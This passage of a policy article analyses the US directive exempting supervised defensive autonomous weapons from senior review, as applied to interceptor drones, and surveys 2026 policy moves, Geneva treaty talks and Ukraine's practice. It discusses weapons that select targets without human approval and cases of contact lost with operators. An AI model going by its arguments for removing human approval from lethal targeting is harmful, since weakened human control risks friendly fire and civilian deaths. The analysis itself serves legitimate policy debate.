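Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The 12 Shaheds could similarly split up among 30 others. An interceptor might then attack a drone that no operator had selected, and the directive does not explain how far the original approval extends.

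### A base, a truck, a robot and a squad on foot

The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the weapon must also be for "local defense" against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks". The directive's glossary defines none of these terms, though it refers readers to a military dictionary for "materiel". The wording gives uneven results when applied to four things that a small drone might attack.

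| What the weapon protects | Exempt from senior review? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A base with people on it | Yes | Supervised, equipment targets only, local defence, urgent or massed attack |
| A truck with a driver | Yes | The same |
| An uncrewed vehicle on operations | Yes | Supervised, equipment targets only |
| Soldiers on foot | Not named | Senior review or a waiver |

In the simplest case, interceptors that protect a staffed airfield from a raid are exempt. The 2023 version added "networked defense", so the exemption also covers a launcher several kilometres from the airfield. Read literally, it would not cover interceptors protecting an unstaffed radio mast or electricity substation, because it applies to installations "with personnel".

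Breaking Defense reads the exemption as still allowing a networked weapon to fire when its remote supervisor has lost contact and nobody else is on site. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. But the definition concerns the weapon's design, so a weapon designed for supervision may still qualify while contact is lost. Interceptors would commonly lose contact, because they often fly where jamming is heavy.

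A truck with a driver is a "platform with onboard personnel", so the exemption covers an interceptor on its roof or one launched from a nearby vehicle on the same network. An FPV drone that appears 300 metres away is surely a time-critical attack. The wording therefore fits trucks well, and they are among the targets that most need protection.

The exemption is wider for uncrewed vehicles. The paragraph covering them, which the Pentagon added in 2023, requires a supervisor and limits targets to equipment, but it omits the conditions "local defense" and "time-critical or saturation attacks". Read literally, it restricts a weapon less when it protects a robot than when it protects a truck driver. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon in enemy territory could count as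 defending the vehicle that carries it. He imagined a robot dog with a cannon that wandered near enemy tanks and fought them, although no senior official had approved the weapon. The tanks would count as equipment targets even though they would have people inside.

The exemption for defence could also protect attacks. A relay drone, for example, is a remotely piloted vehicle, so the exemption would seem to cover a weapon that automatically attacks enemy drones approaching the relay. This would apply even if the relay were guiding FPV drones towards enemy trucks at the time.

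Soldiers crossing a field on foot are neither an installation nor a platform, though a trench might count as an installation. If the soldiers had a robot to carry their packs, a weapon defending the robot would be exempt, but the same weapon would not be exempt if it defended only the soldiers. Captain Yabchanka, the Ukrainian officer who wanted a mobile and autonomous defence against FPV drones, commands ground robots, so the exemption would cover an American unit like his more clearly than the infantry beside it.

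Despite the gap, the US Army could still put an infantry interceptor through the senior review or ask for a waiver. But the extra step applies where the speed argument for automation is strongest, because soldiers on foot often see an FPV drone only at the last moment, while a base with good radar may have minutes to respond to a Shahed.

### The case for treating defence differently

People who favour a defensive exception argue that when missiles or drones are seconds away, waiting for a person to approve each shot may let soldiers die. The US Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot have long had automatic modes for this reason. A drone has nobody aboard, so shooting one down kills no one directly, and mistaking a friendly drone for an enemy one usually destroys only equipment. The defence also works near something its owner has chosen to protect and responds only to an attack. A supervisor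 can stop it if something goes wrong.

They can also argue that automation protects civilians. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper claiming that automatic identification, selection and engagement can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less collateral damage. If so, requiring approval for every drone could lead to deaths on both counts. The argument is strong for a ship under missile attack. Whether it holds for interceptor drones depends on how well they meet four conditions: the target is an object, the area is bounded, the threat is urgent and a person can intervene.

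An exception for weapons that target only objects gives no protection to an aircraft that the software misidentifies. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were defending against missiles, which are also objects. The danger of the exception therefore depends less on the intended target than on what else is flying nearby. Limiting the size and altitude of targets would protect a passing helicopter better than limiting targets to "materiel", since a helicopter is also equipment.

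An interceptor drone may also be able to attack ground targets, as LITAVR reportedly can, and these are often trucks with drivers in them. The directive addresses this by exempting particular uses rather than whole weapons, so commanders need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon for anything outside the exemption. The hardware of an anti-aircraft missile battery largely enforces this rule because the battery is poorly suited to attacking trucks, but for an interceptor drone the rule may depend on a software setting and on the crew following orders.

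**The area is bounded.** A Sting that can operate 25 kilometres from its crew could reach an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. The handheld Yolka, with a range of three kilometres, covers about 28. Either area might contain villages, roads and other units' drones. The directive sets no maximum distance for "local defense", but an army can set one, for example by limiting flight time. An interceptor that flies at 40 m/s and has to give up after 15 seconds can get no further than 600 metres from its launcher, so it covers just over one square kilometre.

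Such a limit would barely hinder defence against FPV drones. In the earlier timing example, the interceptor had to meet the attacker 200 metres out, which took five seconds. A crew hunting Shaheds needs far more room, but it usually also has far more time. The limit is therefore easiest to accept when the defender has the least time.

Many of the drones that interceptors destroy are not about to hit anything. Relay and reconnaissance drones usually stay in the air for much longer than a person needs to decide whether to shoot them down. In Tochnyi's collection of filmed interceptions, which is not a representative sample, 850 of the 870 targets were reconnaissance drones. If software had selected those 850 targets to protect bases or crewed vehicles, the wording on "time-critical or saturation attacks" would probably not have covered them unless they came in a mass attack.

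Troops can use a reconnaissance drone to direct artillery, so leaving it alone for ten minutes can be deadly. That is a good reason to shoot it down quickly, but ten minutes is enough time for a person to approve the shot. The case for an exception would have to rest on a shortage of people to approve all the targets, not on the time available for each one.

The condition that a person can intervene conflicts with urgency. An interceptor that meets an FPV drone after five seconds gives its supervisor five seconds to notice a mistake and stop the attack. The driving studies that Americans for Responsible Innovation cited found that people needed about three seconds to grasp a situation, which would leave the supervisor perhaps two to act. The interceptor flew for 29 seconds to reach the propeller-driven Shahed in the same example. That is enough time for real supervision, but also enough for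 the crew to launch first and have someone approve the target during the flight.

A supervisor who has time to veto an attack on a single target generally has time to approve it too. The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto matters more in a mass attack. One person watching 30 interceptors might stop the two that seem to be chasing the wrong aircraft but be unable to confirm the targets of the other 28. Supervision with a veto makes most sense there, provided the screen draws attention to the doubtful cases. Against a lone FPV drone at close range, the supervisor adds little protection, which depends mostly on the commander's earlier decision about where and when to switch the system on.

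These conditions support a much narrower exception than one for "defence" in general. It would cover attacks on small uncrewed aircraft approaching a protected place or person, within a few hundred metres and for a short period, in airspace that friendly aircraft have been told to avoid. Those protected would include infantry, whom the directive does not name. The exception would leave out relay and reconnaissance drones, and most single Shaheds that radar has picked up early. Even for this narrow exception, nobody has published evidence that the software makes few enough mistakes.

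### Whether autonomy spreads from defence to attack

The main objection to a defensive exception is that armies will carry the same autonomy over to weapons that attack people. FPV crews adopted terminal guidance to hit vehicles despite jamming, and it was added to interceptors later. This order contradicts the simplest version of the objection, in which the technology starts in interceptors and then moves to attack drones.

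Software that selects targets in attacks also predates the newest interceptors. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. MaXon's interceptor, which Ukraine called 95 per cent automated, made its first confirmed kills 16 months later, and a person still chooses its targets. Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and attacks them, has arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon since the early 1990s. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

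If the reports about the V2U are right, technology for choosing ground targets is already in use. The reports don't show that interceptors contributed to it. Showing that would require tracing software, a supplier or an order from an air defence programme to an attack drone, and no such link has come to light. Some versions of the V2U also carry a radio for real-time control, so the drone's ability to attack alone doesn't prove that it did so in any particular strike.

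Autonomy could also spread if armies let weapons use more of the abilities they already have. Just Security points out that weapons can often do more than armies allow. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The quadcopters Ukraine used to attack Russian airfields in June 2025 could identify and prioritise targets, but operators chose the final ones on their screens. If only policy limits such weapons, an argument for relaxing it in one area may also persuade people to relax it in another.

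There is some evidence that the argument is spreading this way. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the US military picks targets of all kinds, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The unpublished document envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is the argument from speed without the conditions that make it plausible for air defence, because the targets may have people in them and may be far from anything the United States is protecting.

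The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any weapon. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. Bloomberg's account does not suggest that the doctrine's argument came from air defence, and the worry about rivals would exist even without interceptors.

The history of automatic air defence weighs against the objection. Aegis and Patriot have had automatic modes for decades, but Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use. The Pentagon has not stated this directly. If the reading is correct, an exception for defence can last a long time without undoing the limits on attack.

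Interceptor drones may test that record because they are easier to adapt to other uses than a missile battery. The Pentagon is also bringing together the separate organisations that handle attack and defence. In mid-2026 it put one manager in charge of investment in both drones and counter-drone systems, and it is now setting up a single command for the military's uncrewed forces. Shared management makes it easier to reuse software, which may be sensible, but it also makes it more important to enforce the directive's rule that an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its intended targets change substantially.

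### How urgency entered American policy

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said the military did not have the authority to take people out of the loop, because existing policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise an engagement. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, a repost of the Pentagon's report, also quotes him as expecting pressure for faster systems once swarms reached hundreds or thousands of drones.

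Pelini described a stricter rule than Directive 3000.09, which already exempted supervised defences from senior review and has never required a human in the loop. The report attributed the human-in-the-loop requirement to the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. Changing the directive alone might therefore not let an American crew switch its interceptors to automatic. Commanders could also tighten or loosen the practice while the directive stayed the same.

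Five years later, on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum does not mention drones or air defence. Its stated reasons for urgency are the pace of AI development and the need to stay ahead of rivals, rather than the few seconds an operator may have to respond to an attack.

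The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. It does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its requirement is closer to supervising an interceptor than to approving each target. But it also requires systems to respect the chain of command, the law and existing policy, and it leaves commanders responsible for the result. The updated directive could keep the current standard of judgement without contradicting the memorandum.

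A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the speed of the update. He warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might provoke a mistake on purpose. If an American weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts US forces, that country might restrict US access to its bases and airspace. An enemy who learned what an automatic air defence system treats as hostile might also trick it into firing at a friendly aircraft.

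Gallego asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether it regularly told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June but had received none when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the following week. A defence official told the site that "a human operator has always been in the loop" under the directive (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may be how the military uses its weapons, but it does not match the directive's text, which expressly covers supervised weapons that choose their own targets.

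Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, was less worried than Gallego. He expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the new text contained, and thought Congress could help by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already moved in that direction on 10 June, when it finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keeps records of how it selected its targets. These provisions would not require a person to approve each target, so a supervised interceptor could still comply, but an interceptor that nobody could stop after it lost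 its link might not.

The draft would also create a central record of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. For interceptors, this record could matter more than another definition, because nobody has published how often their software locks onto the wrong object. But the Pentagon's testing office would have to check the weapons, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

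### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on speeding up counter-drone equipment, and the Pentagon published it on 2 October. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials who approve such equipment must now treat delay as an operational risk. An official who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If nobody acts on a request within 30 days, the applicant must inform Hegseth's office.

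The memo does not change the rules on operational use, as the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a repost of the Pentagon's announcement, expressly states. A crew that needed permission to fire before the memo still needs it. Hegseth wants to remove delays in radio licensing, safety checks, legal reviews and permission to connect equipment to military networks. He wants that permission to take days or weeks instead of months. Faster licensing would get interceptors to bases sooner, but it would not give crews more time to respond to a drone.

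The memo could still affect how carefully the military examines automatic weapons before using them. It sets a normal limit of ten days for legal reviews, once the lawyers have the information they need, and bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This avoids pointless work on a radar or a net, but it is harder to decide whether an update to recognition software counts as a material change. An update that enables an interceptor to recognise a new Russian drone might also make it more likely to attack a Ukrainian or American one. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after changes to a weapon's software, and the memo does not remove that requirement.

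According to ExecutiveGov, the memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. That is reasonable, because leaving a base undefended also has consequences. But an official who refuses approval must report the refusal to the task force with written reasons, and there is no matching requirement for an approval that later turns out badly. An official who is unsure therefore has an incentive to approve the equipment, or to give one of the temporary approvals that the memo encourages when testing suggests a low or manageable risk.

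Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. It tells officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction changed which lawyers handle the reviews, removing references to a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's drone programmes and sending completed reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

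### The missing update

Trump's 90-day deadline for a new Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September. No updated version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may have finished a draft without releasing it. Trump's memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public. Congress should still hear of any change because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain its reasons.

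Work on the weapons is going ahead without the new directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan dated 30 November for a new headquarters to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. The Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October. If the directive has not been issued by then, the command will build its forces under an exemption whose wording covers uncrewed vehicles more broadly than soldiers on foot.

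### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict all others. Since 2021 it has suggested using the rest only against objects that are military by nature, limiting how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, keeping them away from civilians, and ensuring that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time.

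An interceptor that chose its own targets would fall under the restrictions rather than the ban, as long as its users could predict what it would attack. Software that had not been trained on a new model of friendly drone might fail that test. A short-range defence over an empty field could meet the suggested limits, but one that intercepted Shaheds over Kyiv without human approval would have trouble doing so because civilians live below. The Red Cross position is therefore closer to the narrow exception outlined above than to the American exemption, which does not mention civilians, although the law of war still protects them.

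Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that relays Reuters.

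The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November after an overnight final session. It gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

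The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. That vote shows wide support for talks, but the countries that build many of the weapons can block a decision in Geneva, which they cannot do in the General Assembly.

No treaty specific to autonomous weapons will settle whether interceptor drones qualify for a defensive exception until 2028 at the earliest. Existing law still requires a commander not to direct attacks at civilians, and to weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage, whether a person or a program selects the drone to attack. States that want an exception will have a chance to write it into the new instrument. Its limits on distance, duration and type of target would determine whether it covers a few seconds above a trench or a permanent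 automatic defence around a city.

### Ukraine's practice

Ukraine has a stronger claim to urgency than any of the large powers that resisted binding rules, except Russia, which is also under drone attack. Yet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Ukraine was among the countries in Geneva that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, while Russia drew out the talks to prevent tougher limits.

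Ukraine's public descriptions of its interceptors are consistent with that position, since an operator still approves the attack in both the 95 per cent system and LITAVR's automatic version. As described, this is stricter than the American exemption for supervised defences.

That does not prove that requiring human approval is harmless. Ukraine's automated systems have mostly hunted Shaheds, which leave time for approval, and some drones may have got through because an operator was slow. The practice may not last either, since Fedorov now wants an interceptor with no operator. If Ukraine drops human approval, the most likely good reason would be the close defence of soldiers and vehicles against FPV drones, where a ten-second approval can use up all the available time.
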